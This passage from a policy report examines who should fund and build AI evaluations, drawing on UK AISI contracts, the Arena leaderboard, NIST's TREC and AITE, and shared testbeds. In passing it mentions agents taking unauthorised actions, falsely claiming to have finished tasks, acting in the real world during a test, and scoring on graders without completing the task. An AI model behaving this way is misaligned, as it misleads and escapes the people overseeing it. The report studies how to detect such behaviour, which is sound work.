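Developers pay for a lot of testing because they need to know whether a model works before they sell it, and they capture much of the value of that knowledge through better products. Consistent with this, 68% of the evaluations in the system-card study were internal. Developers have less reason to pay for tests that mainly help regulators or other people's customers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer at 25% for third-party replication of its evaluations. The developer promised outside stress tests of its safeguards only where it judged them warranted, and made no explicit promise to have any evaluation replicated.

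Developers also buy environments for training their agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and improves through feedback on its success. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that this method made up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies training data, by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Each task needs its own environment, such as a banking website that allows for almost every step a customer might take, and an agentic evaluation needs nearly the same thing.

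The sums are large, although the published figures cover more than environments. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500m a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Sacra's investor research report *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts annualised revenue at $2bn for Mercor, which recruits experts for AI training, and $1.5bn for Scale AI.

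Private actors will pay high fixed costs when they keep the benefit, but this spending produces few public tests. A developer has little reason to publish an environment that gives its model an advantage, and once a model has trained in an environment, its score there is weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar work. Heavy private demand may also make the experts more expensive for public funders.

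Arena is the best counterexample to the underinvestment argument. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, and the votes produce a free public ranking. LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, announced in January that it had raised $150m at a valuation of $1.7bn. It also sells evaluations to businesses and AI labs, and says it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Annualised sales of these evaluations passed $30m in December 2025, less than four months after the service began. They reached $100m in June 2026, and the company later raised another $200m at a valuation of $3.1bn, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

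The Next Web (2026) cautions that Arena's customers pay for what they use, so its revenue may not recur as subscription income would. However, Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that a similar company in the same market had annualised revenue of $60m in July 2026, mainly from contracts with leading developers.

Arena has a commercial reason to keep its ranking free, because the ranking attracts the visitors whose votes go into the analytics it sells. Visitors also write the prompts and judge the answers, so Arena avoids much of the expert labour that is the main cost of an agentic suite. The method works best where an ordinary user can recognise a good answer. It's much less suited to judging whether an agent has decided a benefits claim correctly or could break into a hospital's network. Arena has started to move towards such questions with a new ranking that covers unauthorised actions and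 false claims to have finished a task.

Specialised private organisations also test AI developers' systems, but much of what they find is not published. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that these organisations negotiate a separate contract with each developer, and that the terms often restrict disclosure.

There is little evidence that buyers of AI systems fill the gap in evaluation. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly licensed an AI product under terms that banned any "test or review" of it. The school had the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. They also describe a leading law firm that tried out an AI legal assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring its benefit. These are only two anecdotes, and Esposito and Zhang describe heavy spending by other companies on human review and monitoring after deployment. But each company solves much the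 same problem alone and adds nothing to a shared stock of tests. Total private spending can therefore be wastefully high while nobody pays for a test that all of them could use.

### Tests for public-sector work

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues looked for that kind of gap in 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks. They wanted tests that covered public-sector work and used realistic tasks that depend on one another, as the steps of an administrative process do. The tests also had to report cost and fairness, meaning how performance differs between groups of people.

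Their analysis narrowed 640 papers to 518 that tested agents. Of those, 308 used realistic tasks, and 94 of the 308 also linked the tasks into a process. Eight of the 94 concerned the public sector, and none of the eight met the requirement on cost and fairness. Of the 518 papers, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and one reported both.

Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model for most of the labelling and checked it against 54 papers they had labelled by hand. They argue that the model is unlikely to have missed a benchmark that met every criterion, because it generally judged criteria to be met more often than the human annotators did. But in the comparison it classed only 15.2% of papers as relevant to the public sector, while the annotators classed 23.5% as relevant, so eight may be an undercount. The model also agreed poorly with the annotators on which benchmarks were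 process-based. The finding that so few papers report fairness is more reliable, because the model and the annotators agreed well on it and gave similar rates.

The gap is what one would expect if agencies benefit from such tests without paying the people who make them, but there are other explanations. Rystrøm and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers follow technical convention and use whatever data are easily available. The researchers also set their criteria without considering whether a benchmark could feasibly meet them, and a search of research papers misses tests that companies sell or keep private.

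Public agencies could be customers too. Ho and colleagues cite 1,700 uses of AI that US federal agencies reported in 2024, which suggests considerable potential demand. But the first agency to pay for a test of AI in, say, benefits processing would bear the whole development cost, while other agencies could use the result. Agencies might solve this by buying the test jointly, without a new national programme.

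### Secret tests can be sold

Esposito and Zhang call a benchmark a public good because, once it becomes a public standard, nobody can stop non-payers from using it. That is true of a published set of tasks, but the owner of a secret test can decide whose system to score and who may see the report, and can charge for both. Esposito and Zhang also recommend protecting live test items, which would make tests easier to sell and so weaken the claim that private producers can't recover their costs. A published score is still a public good, even if the tasks behind it are secret.

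In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare tests that are kept secret to different degrees. They distinguish a benchmark's content, which includes the questions, answers and scoring rules, from its design, which covers what it should measure and the evidence that it does.

| Test | Operator | Content | Design | Main weakness |
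|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face Recognition Vendor Test | NIST | Secret | Published protocols and detailed reports | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
| SEAL | Scale AI, a company | Secret | Broad categories public, details hidden | The operator also supplies training data to developers |
| Chatbot Arena, now Arena | A university project that became a company | New prompts from users, with a public scoring formula | Largely open | Developers can try several versions and publish the best |
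| HELM | Stanford University | Public | Extensively documented | Models may have trained on the questions |

Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST's test and HELM as high and trust in SEAL as moderate. These ratings are their own judgements, not survey results, and most of them work at Stanford, which runs HELM. Their case against SEAL is still persuasive, because researchers can't reproduce its scores or examine the errors, and its tasks may resemble the training data that Scale AI has sold to the developers it evaluates.

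Truong and colleagues recommend keeping test questions secret but making the test's design public, as with the SAT, the American university entrance test. The College Board keeps live SAT questions confidential but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. To show how misleading public questions can be, Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming-contest site but none of ten recent ones.

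AI tests are harder to keep secret than the SAT. An evaluator who tests a model through a developer's servers has to send the questions there, and the developer may record them, so each use makes the test a little less secret. A company that sells secret tests therefore has to keep writing new tasks and faces the same renewal costs as a public body. Its customers also have to trust that it has done the work well.

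### Shaping a test in one's own favour

Private money can also distort what a test measures. Esposito and Zhang extend their model to a company that tries to influence a benchmark's design. The weight of task $j$ becomes

$$\omega_j = \omega_j^0 + \lambda \ell_i a_{ij},$$

where $\omega_j^0$ is the weight without interference and $\ell_i$ is company $i$'s effort to influence the design. The term $a_{ij}$ shows whether the task suits that company's system, and $\lambda$ measures how open the designers are to influence. The reward for interfering grows with $\lambda$ and with how much money or regulatory approval depends on the score.

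Suppose one system scores 90% on programming tasks and 60% on customer service, while its rival scores 70% and 80%. With equal weights, both average 75%. If programming counts for 70% of the total, the first system leads by 81% to 73%, although neither system has changed. The company can get the same result without openly altering any weights, by choosing which tasks go into the test and when to retire unfavourable ones.

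Esposito and Zhang conclude that private incentives produce too few independent tests and too many flattering ones, though they don't count either. A test that looks neutral can still favour some developers if those developers control which of their results appear. Truong and colleagues relay a report that Meta tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest. Even if all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the best score would on average have been about two standard errors too high.

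Commercial ties between evaluators and labs affect how far others can rely on private evaluations. Several OpenAI models lead Arena's preliminary ranking for unauthorised actions and false claims, and Arena has named OpenAI as one of the labs it works with. Customers who pay to improve their models might simply end up with better models, so this is not evidence of bias. But a regulator who wanted to use the ranking would have to be able to rule bias out.

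### Whether developers should pay

One objection to public funding is that developers create the risks and earn the profits, so they should pay for the tests. If taxpayers pay instead, they subsidise the systems that need the most testing. US procurement law already partly reflects this view. Ho and colleagues note that government contractors must keep evidence that their products meet the contract's quality requirements. An agency can also demand a test of the first example of an unproven product before committing to buy more.

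The main difficulty is that developers who pay for tests usually also choose the testers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes tests by developers and their contractors from third-party tests, and argues that risk assessments are more trustworthy when the assessors have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. It adds that thousands of people are willing to test AI systems, far more than developers could employ or hire. A rule that only required developers to buy more tests would not provide most of that independence and variety.

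But developers can pay for an evaluation without controlling it, if somebody else chooses the evaluator, approves the tasks and decides what to publish, and if the fee doesn't depend on the result. A government could arrange this through a levy on developers or through its purchasing contracts. Ho and colleagues suggest that agencies could make vendors hire third-party evaluators. They cite a field experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) on polluting firms in India as evidence that independent auditors report more truthfully. That finding may only partly apply to AI, because pollution is measured in agreed units, while an AI evaluator also has to decide what to measure. Requiring a vendor to hire an evaluator also leaves the choice with the vendor unless the agency approves or assigns one.

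The reply answers most of the objection, but government still has to set the charge and protect the evaluator from the company paying it. Some tests also have no obvious developer to bill. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, for example, neither government could easily have charged the model's Chinese developer. And if a test is mainly meant to show whether an AI agent saves an agency time, it makes more sense for the agency to pay than the developer, because the test informs a purchase and has little to do with risk.

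### Four questions for a funder

A funder can't use the model to find the value of α for a particular test, but can make a workable estimate of whether private money will be enough by answering four questions.

**Who benefits?** The funder should identify the people whose decisions the result would change. If nearly all of them work for one developer, that developer can pay. If they are spread across regulators, hospitals and the public, α is probably low.

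**Can the producer exclude people who don't pay?** The answer may differ for the tasks, the testing service and the result. A company can sell access to a secret test, but selling the result only to subscribers defeats the purpose if the test is meant to warn the public.

Expressions of interest are weak evidence that buyers will pay the fixed cost, since each would prefer that someone else go first. To test demand, the funder can publish a specification and ask for binding commitments. In the worked case, buyers would have to commit $2m before development began. If they do, the funder does not need to pay.

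Others are less likely to trust a result that the buyer funded if the buyer can choose the evaluator, influence the tasks or suppress a bad score. Even a well-funded private test may then be useless to a regulator.

The table applies these questions to four kinds of test. The answers are judgements based on the evidence above, and a funder would need to check them against an actual proposal.

| Test | Who benefits | Can non-payers be excluded? | Would a buyer pay the fixed cost? | Would others trust the result? |
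|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's check of its own agent | Mostly the developer | Yes | Yes | Not without outside checks, but few others need it |
| A ranking based on users' votes | Developers and the public | From the analytics, but not from the ranking | Yes, as Arena shows | Only if developers can't pick which versions appear |
| A test of agents that process benefits claims | Many agencies and their claimants | Yes, if the tasks stay secret | Probably no single agency | Yes, if vendors don't control the tasks |
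| A simulated attack on a corporate network | Developers, regulators and the public | Not from a public warning | Perhaps for the environment, less likely for public reporting | Not if the developer can block publication |

Given these answers, neither of the first two tests needs a subsidy. Agencies could try to buy the benefits test jointly before asking for new money. The case for public funding is strongest for the simulated attack, particularly for running the test independently and publishing the result, since a commercial supplier may already have built the environment.

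## Choosing who should build an evaluation

A funder paying for a simulated network attack has to find someone to build it. The AI company whose model is being tested may know the model best, but it has a stake in the result. A government institute has no such stake, but it may not employ anyone who can attack a network.

Thurnherr and colleagues wrote their 2025 memo to help governments with such choices. It offers a way to reason about them but no data on which builders have produced better tests. Its 15 authors include staff of Apollo Research, SecureBio and UK AISI, all of which could gain from public spending on evaluations.

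### Four routes

A government institute can build the test itself. It has no commercial interest in the score, can keep the tasks secure and may have access to classified information. UK AISI, for example, developed its own benchmark for early signs that models can replicate themselves. But building a test this way takes a lot of public money and staff time, and does little to help outside evaluators develop. The institute can also make design mistakes. UK AISI says its design choices partly enabled an incident in which an agent took real-world action during a test.

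The institute can also build the test jointly with contractors. This gives it specialist skills and lets it keep close oversight, and some contractors can obtain security clearance. But joint work is expensive too, and someone has to coordinate it.

One UK AISI contract shows how a buyer can keep control of such work. The supplier had to design a realistic corporate network and attack tasks within it, all to run on the institute's Inspect software. Each task had to come with a solver to show that it was possible, an automatic grader and human baselines. The contract barred the supplier from trying the tasks on any model whose use is logged, presumably because the model's developer could then see them. Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's register of public contracts, lists the price as £999,600 and the supplier as "SpecOpsInc" of Seattle. This is probably SpecterOps, the institute's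 cyber-range contractor.

UK AISI has bought other work in a similar way. Another Contracts Finder (2025) notice records £590,500 for the security company Hack The Box to build attack scenarios for critical infrastructure, with the same list of deliverables. Contracts Finder (2024) records an early cyber evaluation contract, worth £293,151, as a direct award. Competition was much stronger for a £5m research and evaluation contract that went to Rethink Priorities UK in July 2025. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists 18 bids and weights quality at 70% and price at 20%.

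Funding third parties to work independently lets several groups try experimental methods and replicate one another's work, and it gives the field more capable evaluators. But the funder sees less of the development process and has less control over quality.

UK AISI's closest example of this route is a bounty programme from late 2024, though it paid prizes rather than grants. UK AISI invited outsiders to design agentic tests of dangerous autonomous behaviour. Its technical staff reviewed the designs, and applicants who reached the building stage were to receive £2,000 for computing. A finished task that met the criteria would typically earn £3,000 to £15,000, at £100 to £200 per development hour. That covers 15 to 150 hours of work, less than the 200 design hours per task in the worked budget, although the institute offered more for exceptional tasks. Paying on success protects the funder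 from bad work, but it may deter experts who can earn a guaranteed fee elsewhere.

The institute's ordinary grants pay mainly for research. Its Challenge Fund awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project and usually pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. UK AISI's *Grants* page says proposals should offer research that would not otherwise happen, which is sensible given how much testing private actors already fund. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes a separate programme that made 20 awards of up to £200,000 for protecting critical infrastructure and other systems that society relies on. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI supports together with other governments, companies and philanthropies, awarded over £27m to more than 60 projects in its first round. Benchmark design is one of its research areas, so only part of that money could go to evaluations.

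AI companies can also fund outside builders. The AI Safety Fund, run by an industry body of AI developers, chose one group of projects from over 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists among the grantees SecureBio, funded to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois, funded to test the cybersecurity risks of agents that use computers.

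Finally, the AI company can build the test itself. It has the expertise and access to its own model, and this option costs taxpayers little. A government could rely on voluntary commitments, require particular tests, or require companies to spend part of their budget or computing power on the science of evaluation. But the company has a conflict of interest, and outsiders see little of how it develops the test.

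### Who is able and who is suitable

The memo's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing between these routes, but the text has only eight numbered ones, four about the risk and four about the method. Expertise appears in both lists, so there are seven distinct criteria.

Four factors mostly determine who can build the test: expertise, access to classified information, access to models, and cost. Expertise covers both the subject and the testing method. Few private organisations can work with classified material, and none can work with the most sensitive material. But Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating how often tests need classified material. Many biological tests, for instance, can do without it by measuring how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems.

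How much model access a builder needs depends on the method and on how the company releases the model. A builder can often design a task environment without seeing the model that will use it. A method that must be repeatedly adjusted to one model requires much more access. Testing for misuse of a model that anyone can download also requires much more access, because criminals could retrain the model and the builder has to be able to do the same. Access is harder to get before release, since companies want to protect their designs from competitors. The cost criterion is whether the builder can pay for the experts, data and computing.

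The other three criteria help to choose the most suitable candidate from those able to build the evaluation. If harm could occur soon and no adequate test exists, speed matters more. If a mistake could hurt many people, the builder's incentives need to match the public's interest in preventing that harm. If they don't match, a public body must be able to verify the test. The memo's criterion for this is whether the public body would notice that a test didn't work, and how long that would take. Good documentation, established methods and replication by other researchers make checking easier.

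The memo applies this sorting to three examples. It recommends that government institutes build a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because the work involves classified information and deep access to the model. For a study of whether a model helps people with unclassified biological information, it recommends funding several third parties and perhaps also requiring AI companies to build tests that others can verify. It recommends the same for cyber misuse tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

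The criteria have no weights, so two careful officials could reach different answers. If the fastest builder also has the worst conflict of interest, officials can use the framework to see the trade-off, but not to decide how much weight to give speed.

### How other industries divide the work

The argument that public bodies should take on the riskiest work draws on *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one for online platforms in the EU. Public bodies did more of the work where the potential harm to outsiders was large, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify. Their share was also larger in markets with only a few large companies, where there is less auditing to do.

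In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body checks the auditors. Audits of company accounts also rely mostly on private auditors.

This pattern is weaker evidence about who should build tests than about who should run and judge them. In nuclear cybersecurity, one of the most critical cases, public bodies judge the evidence, but every type of auditor helps develop the audits. Stein and colleagues expect the same for AI. They didn't measure how well any of the regimes works, and they say their method can't show causation. Three of the study's five authors also worked on the memo, so the study and the memo aren't independent.

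It's also unclear which industry AI most resembles. The study scored each industry from 1 to 3 on conditions such as the uncertainty of its risks and the cost of verification. Accounting averaged 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could average anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on the assumptions. Some of the ratings look inconsistent. The study rates market concentration as low for wireless equipment and medium for electric power, although wireless equipment scores higher on the study's own concentration index (557, compared with 211).

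The study also estimates that a public body closely involved in AI auditing would need hundreds of staff in a country like the United States. This estimate depends on scaling other regulators' staff numbers to the size of the AI industry. Nuclear cybersecurity, for example, has about 40 auditing staff, which scales to between 1,250 and 2,000. Stein and colleagues call their estimates rough, and a funder shouldn't use them to set a budget.

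### A network attack and an office task

The criteria give different results for two agentic tests that may look similar to a funder: a simulated attack on a corporate network and a long office task, such as the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0. The table entries are judgements and would need checking against a real proposal.

| Criterion | Simulated network attack | Long office task |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Scarce security specialists | People who do the job, and software engineers |
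| Classified information | Not for an ordinary corporate network | None, though real files may contain personal data |
| Urgency | High if new models could soon help attackers | Set by the date of the purchase |
| Incentives | A mistake could harm outsiders, and the developer gains if the danger looks small | A mistake mainly costs the buyer, and the developer gains if the agent looks useful |
| Model access | Ordinary access for most tests, more for downloadable models | Ordinary access |
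| Cost | About £1m for one UK AISI contract | Probably lower, but the builder must host realistic websites |
| Ease of verification | Hard without security staff | Easier, because office staff can do the task and check the result |

Many organisations, including research groups such as XLANG Lab, can build the office task. Fewer can build a convincing network attack, and the necessary skills are becoming harder to find. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) say in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that relevant tests probably now need human defenders who can detect and counter the attack. Such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and a £15,000 bounty wouldn't pay for one. Their quality also depends on how good the defenders are.

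The incentives criterion rules out the AI company as sole builder of the attack, since outsiders would bear much of the harm if the test missed a danger. The choice between a contract and a grant then depends on how easily the funder can verify the result. A funder can't easily tell from a finished range whether the network is realistic or the grader is sound, so it needs to set the specification and oversee the work, which favours a joint contract. The memo recommends funding third parties for cyber tests with ordinary access. This is reasonable for smaller tasks that several groups can replicate, but less convincing for a single large range with secret tasks.

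For the office task, a grant to a university or non-profit is enough if the agency's own staff try the tasks and inspect the scoring. The agency could even use a test that an AI company built, if the company handed over everything needed to check it and the agency added some secret tasks of its own.

A single fact can change either answer. If the office task used real benefits claims, privacy law might prevent the agency from giving the files to a grantee. The agency would then have to help build the test or pay for realistic invented records. If the network attack relied on classified knowledge of weaknesses, only an institute or cleared contractors could build it. A US executive order directs national security agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to FAS's *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent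 Assessment*.

### A market overseen by government

In the long run, Thurnherr and colleagues want many independent organisations to build evaluations and the government mainly to oversee them. They expect competition to improve quality, and they worry that an institute that builds everything would become a single point of failure if its budget were cut.

Such a market needs help to start. The memo suggests that governments publish tools like Inspect, set documentation standards, accredit evaluators and perhaps temporarily take on some of their legal liability. An institute could also negotiate with AI companies for access to their models, so that evaluators depend less on the companies they test. According to the memo, subsidies are likely to be useful for two to four years. It was published in January 2025, so that period would end between 2027 and 2029.

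American policymakers face a related choice about who should vet models before release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes a process run by CAISI and an alternative that uses private verification organisations of the kind proposed in draft bills in Congress. Private organisations would still need good tests, and a law that created demand for vetting wouldn't settle who should build those tests.

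Governments have good reasons to keep some public builders even if a market develops. Private organisations can't build tests from the most sensitive classified material, and they won't build tests that nobody will pay for (the appropriability problem). The overseer also has to recognise a bad test, and people who have built tests are better at that. Stein and colleagues advise AI institutes to gain expertise by carrying out audits. They found that regulators in several industries learned enough through continued access to write standard guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. This handover may take much longer for agentic tests because they change so quickly. A small permanent team could build the few tests that must stay in government and check the ones the government buys.

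### Signs of a wrong choice

The clearest warning sign is that the funder can't check what it has bought. Before signing a contract, the funder should be able to name the employee who will run the solver, try to cheat the grader and question the human baselines. A working solver proves that a task can be completed, but an agent may still be able to score points without completing it. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that benchmarks for security agents have basic vulnerabilities and deserve the same suspicion as any other product that claims to be secure. If no employee can do this work, the funder should hire a separate reviewer or choose a simpler test.

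Slow delivery is another warning sign. Bidding for UK AISI's corporate network range closed on 20 December 2024, and the contract ended on 30 April 2025, a little over four months later. For the critical infrastructure range, the same interval was almost nine months. If a test stays useful for only about as long as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, much of that time can pass before a slow builder has it ready to run.

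Another risk is that only the original builder can repair or update the test, which leaves the funder with little bargaining power when the tasks need renewal. UK AISI reduced this risk by requiring builders to supply the solutions to every task, but a funder also needs the source files and the right to give them to another supplier. With a grant, the equivalent risk is that the researchers publish a paper and move on, and the test stops working.

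An institute can also keep too much work in-house. If its few security specialists are busy writing mock expense claims for an agent to process, a university could probably have done that work instead.

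## Setting up shared datasets and testbeds

Letting other organisations use a finished evaluation costs much less than having each of them commission its own. In the worked budget, a suite of 50 long tasks costs $3.16m in its first year, of which only $300,000 pays for model runs. If five public bodies each built such a suite and tested six models of their own choosing, they would spend $15.8m. With one shared suite, they would pay for tasks, baselines and staff once and for runs five times, which comes to $4.36m. The shared facility would need extra staff to serve outside users, but sharing would still be cheaper as long as those staff cost less than $11.4m.

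Sharing also makes results comparable. Truong and colleagues warn that a growing number of separate closed benchmarks could fragment the field, with a model ranking high on one leaderboard and low on another. Small evaluators gain most from sharing, because a university group that could never pay $1.86m for tasks and baselines might be able to afford some model runs.

The first risk is leaks, since each organisation that handles the tasks could expose them. If every user had a 5% chance of causing a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 23% with five users and 64% with twenty. Twenty users could afford to replace all the tasks and baselines, since each would pay $93,000. An unnoticed leak is worse, because all twenty would then rely on inflated scores.

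A shared test can also become too narrow a measure. Developers have a reason to train for the test everyone uses, and they may pay less attention to abilities it doesn't cover.

Finally, when a shared facility becomes unavailable, all its users lose it at once. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reports that UK AISI missed the chance to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Later that month, the press reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The companies had not confirmed this. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before release, so it had not lost all access. But if several countries had relied on its testbed for early results, they would all have been missing the same ones.

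### TREC, a shared test since 1992

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a well-documented example of a publicly funded shared test. NIST started it in 1992 to compare methods of information retrieval, the technology behind search engines. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) examines what the programme had achieved. NIST commissioned the study from the research institute RTI International.

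Before TREC, the largest collection in common use for testing search methods had about 12,000 documents. A few researchers had access to larger private collections, but others couldn't verify their results. The lack of a large shared collection held back commercial use as well as research. In the late 1980s, the search company DIALOG hesitated to adopt the computer scientist Gerard Salton's methods because nobody had evaluated them on a large collection. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed building one in Britain in 1975, but the project failed for lack of funding.

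In 1991, Donna Harman of NIST built a collection of about 750,000 documents with money from the US defence research agency DARPA, which wanted it for its own research programme. Harman persuaded DARPA to open the collection to other researchers and to fund a workshop where they could compare their systems. About 25 organisations took part in the first workshop.

A TREC test collection consists of documents, a set of queries, and human judgements about which documents are relevant to each query. Nobody could read 750,000 documents for every query, so TREC adopted pooling, a method from the failed British project. Several systems search the collection, and people judge only the top 100 documents from each. With 25 systems, they judge at most 2,500 documents per query, or one in 300. But a relevant document may go unjudged if none of the systems ranks it highly, and a later, better system might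 then get no credit for finding it.

TREC ran on a yearly cycle. Researchers proposed topics, or "tracks", in November, and a NIST committee chose among them in December. Participants received the documents in March and a new set of queries in May or June, and submitted their results in August. Outsiders could get the queries and judgements several months after the November workshop.

By 2000 NIST had also ended TREC's two original tracks, and it added others on subjects such as question answering, genomics and legal search. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on search. But he told the RTI team that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, because web companies were using much larger collections.

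### What TREC was worth

TREC cost $29.0m between 1991 and 2009, in 2009 dollars. NIST paid $11.2m, DARPA $5.9m and other government bodies, including intelligence agencies, $10.1m. Non-government organisations contributed the remaining $1.9m. That averages about $1.5m a year, roughly half the first-year cost of the suite in the worked budget.

The study's text also gives a total of $41.7m, but its yearly figures add up to $29.0m. A working paper by Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) likewise puts public support at about $29m. The yearly table lists no NIST or DARPA money for 1997, although TREC ran that year, so the cost was probably somewhat higher than $29.0m.

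The benefits were harder to measure. Researchers struggled to say what they would have spent without TREC, because many would have done different research. Rowe and colleagues therefore used contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what something without a market price is worth to them. The survey asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to the respondent's organisation, using the formula

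$$Y = X(M + NRVP).$$

$X$ is the number of years the organisation had used TREC, and $M$ is a data supplier's yearly membership fee, about $20,000 for academics and $200,000 for companies. $N$ is the number of search researchers in the organisation, $R$ is the share of them the respondent could speak for, and $V$ is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000. $P$ started at 50%, and the survey raised it after each yes or lowered it after each no until the respondent's answer changed.

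A company with ten search researchers and ten years of use would first have been asked whether TREC had contributed at least $9.3m. Such a high opening figure could have influenced the answers, a problem economists call starting-point bias. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the better methods needed a larger sample than they could count on.

The survey drew 404 responses, and the analysis used the 93 from people who said they worked for US organisations. They reported benefits of $105m. Extending the estimate to organisations that had not responded raised it to $153m. The study then compared benefits $B_t$ with costs $C_t$ in each year $t$, discounting both at 7% a year:

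$$\text{Benefit-cost ratio} = \frac{\sum_t B_t/1.07^{\,t-1991}}{\sum_t C_t/1.07^{\,t-1991}}.$$

The benefit-to-cost ratio was 3.35 for the reported benefits and 5.07 for the extended estimate. If the true cost had been $41.7m, with the same timing of spending, the ratios would have been about 2.4 and 3.6.

These ratios may be too high. The study acknowledges that its sample probably overrepresents people who valued TREC. Its costs include travel and workshop fees but not the time researchers spent taking part. The study also assumes that nobody else would have created a similar programme. But the figures up to 1997 alone give a ratio of about 2.3, so TREC would probably have been worthwhile even if an equally good programme had replaced it in 1998.

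The ratio also leaves out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents thought that TREC was responsible for about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, which implies that it saved American users up to 3.15 billion hours. Rowe and colleagues considered these estimates too subjective to convert into dollars. The exact ratio is much less certain than the conclusion that TREC paid for itself, which is very probably true, since the reported benefits would have to be more than three times too high for it to have lost money.

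Companies received $90m of the $105m in reported benefits, three times the cost of the programme, so in principle they could have paid for it themselves. But each company would have captured only part of the benefit of its own spending, and public money solved this appropriability problem cheaply.

Agentic evaluations are harder to share than TREC's were. TREC participants ran their own systems on a fixed set of documents and sent in ranked lists, so NIST didn't have to host dozens of live environments. Publishing the answers afterwards also did less damage, because search systems in the 1990s weren't trained on most of the text on the internet.

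### Four current facilities

Some public facilities share data, others software, an environment or a physical site.

| Facility | Operator | Public money | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) | NIST | No budget in the road map | Anyone who accepts the rules, as capacity allows |
| Inspect | UK AISI | Part of the institute's budget | Anyone, free of charge |
| The Last Ones | UK AISI | About £1m for a similar range | Partners that UK AISI chooses |
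| Testing and Experimentation Facilities | Groups of European research and industry organisations | Over €220m for five years, including national contributions | Technology companies in Europe |

NIST launched AITE in July 2026 as a testbed with undisclosed data. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform. Model providers submit a model, which NIST tests on the available datasets in order of arrival. NIST publishes the scores with the models' names and a measure of uncertainty. It protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive government material, according to its *FAQs*.

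The first three tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials for the quantum test, 10,000 for genomics and 3,000 for public safety. In the quantum test, a model sees part of a measurement from a quantum dot device, which traps individual electrons, and must give the probabilities that it shows one dot, two dots or none. In all three tests, the model receives text and images and responds in text. None involves an agent acting over many steps.

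AITE started with results from a single model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1". According to NIST's *AITE Test Results*, the model's mean squared error on the quantum test was 0.27. If NIST averages the error over the three probabilities, as is usual, a model that always answered one third for each would do better, with an error of 0.22 or lower. The result therefore shows that the testbed works, but it tells us little about what current AI can do.

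It is too early to judge uptake, because the evaluation period only began in August 2026. NIST wants AITE to grow to hundreds of tasks, but the road map has no dates for its four phases, which depend on capacity and outside interest. NIST will accept very few new tests and models in the first phase.

UK AISI released its Inspect software as open source in 2024. METR moved its evaluations to Inspect for its January 2026 update, and UK AISI requires some contractors to deliver their tasks in it. Sharing the software saves other evaluators from writing the same basic tools and makes it easier to move a task from one organisation to another.

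The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step cyber range, is much less open. UK AISI and CAISI used it together to test Kimi K3, which shows that a foreign agency can benefit from it. Each additional user increases the risk of a leak, so having few users is not necessarily a failure. The funder should instead judge the range by whether UK AISI and its partners use it to test each important new model.

The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities are meant for products close to market. The European Commission and national governments fund four networks of sites, for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities, which started work in 2023. A company can, for example, test a farm robot in real fields, and small companies can get reduced prices. These facilities are closer to an engineering test centre than to a benchmark, and most of their value comes from giving small companies access to equipment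 and places they couldn't otherwise afford. A useful measure of demand would be how many companies pay for a second test.

### Open or held-out items

Whoever runs a shared test has to decide whether to publish its tasks. Open tasks allow other researchers to repeat the results and find mistakes, while held-out tasks are harder to train on. Esposito and Zhang argue that this choice should be separate from the decision to publish how the test is made and governed. They describe how the validity of a benchmark, $B_t$, changes from one period to the next:

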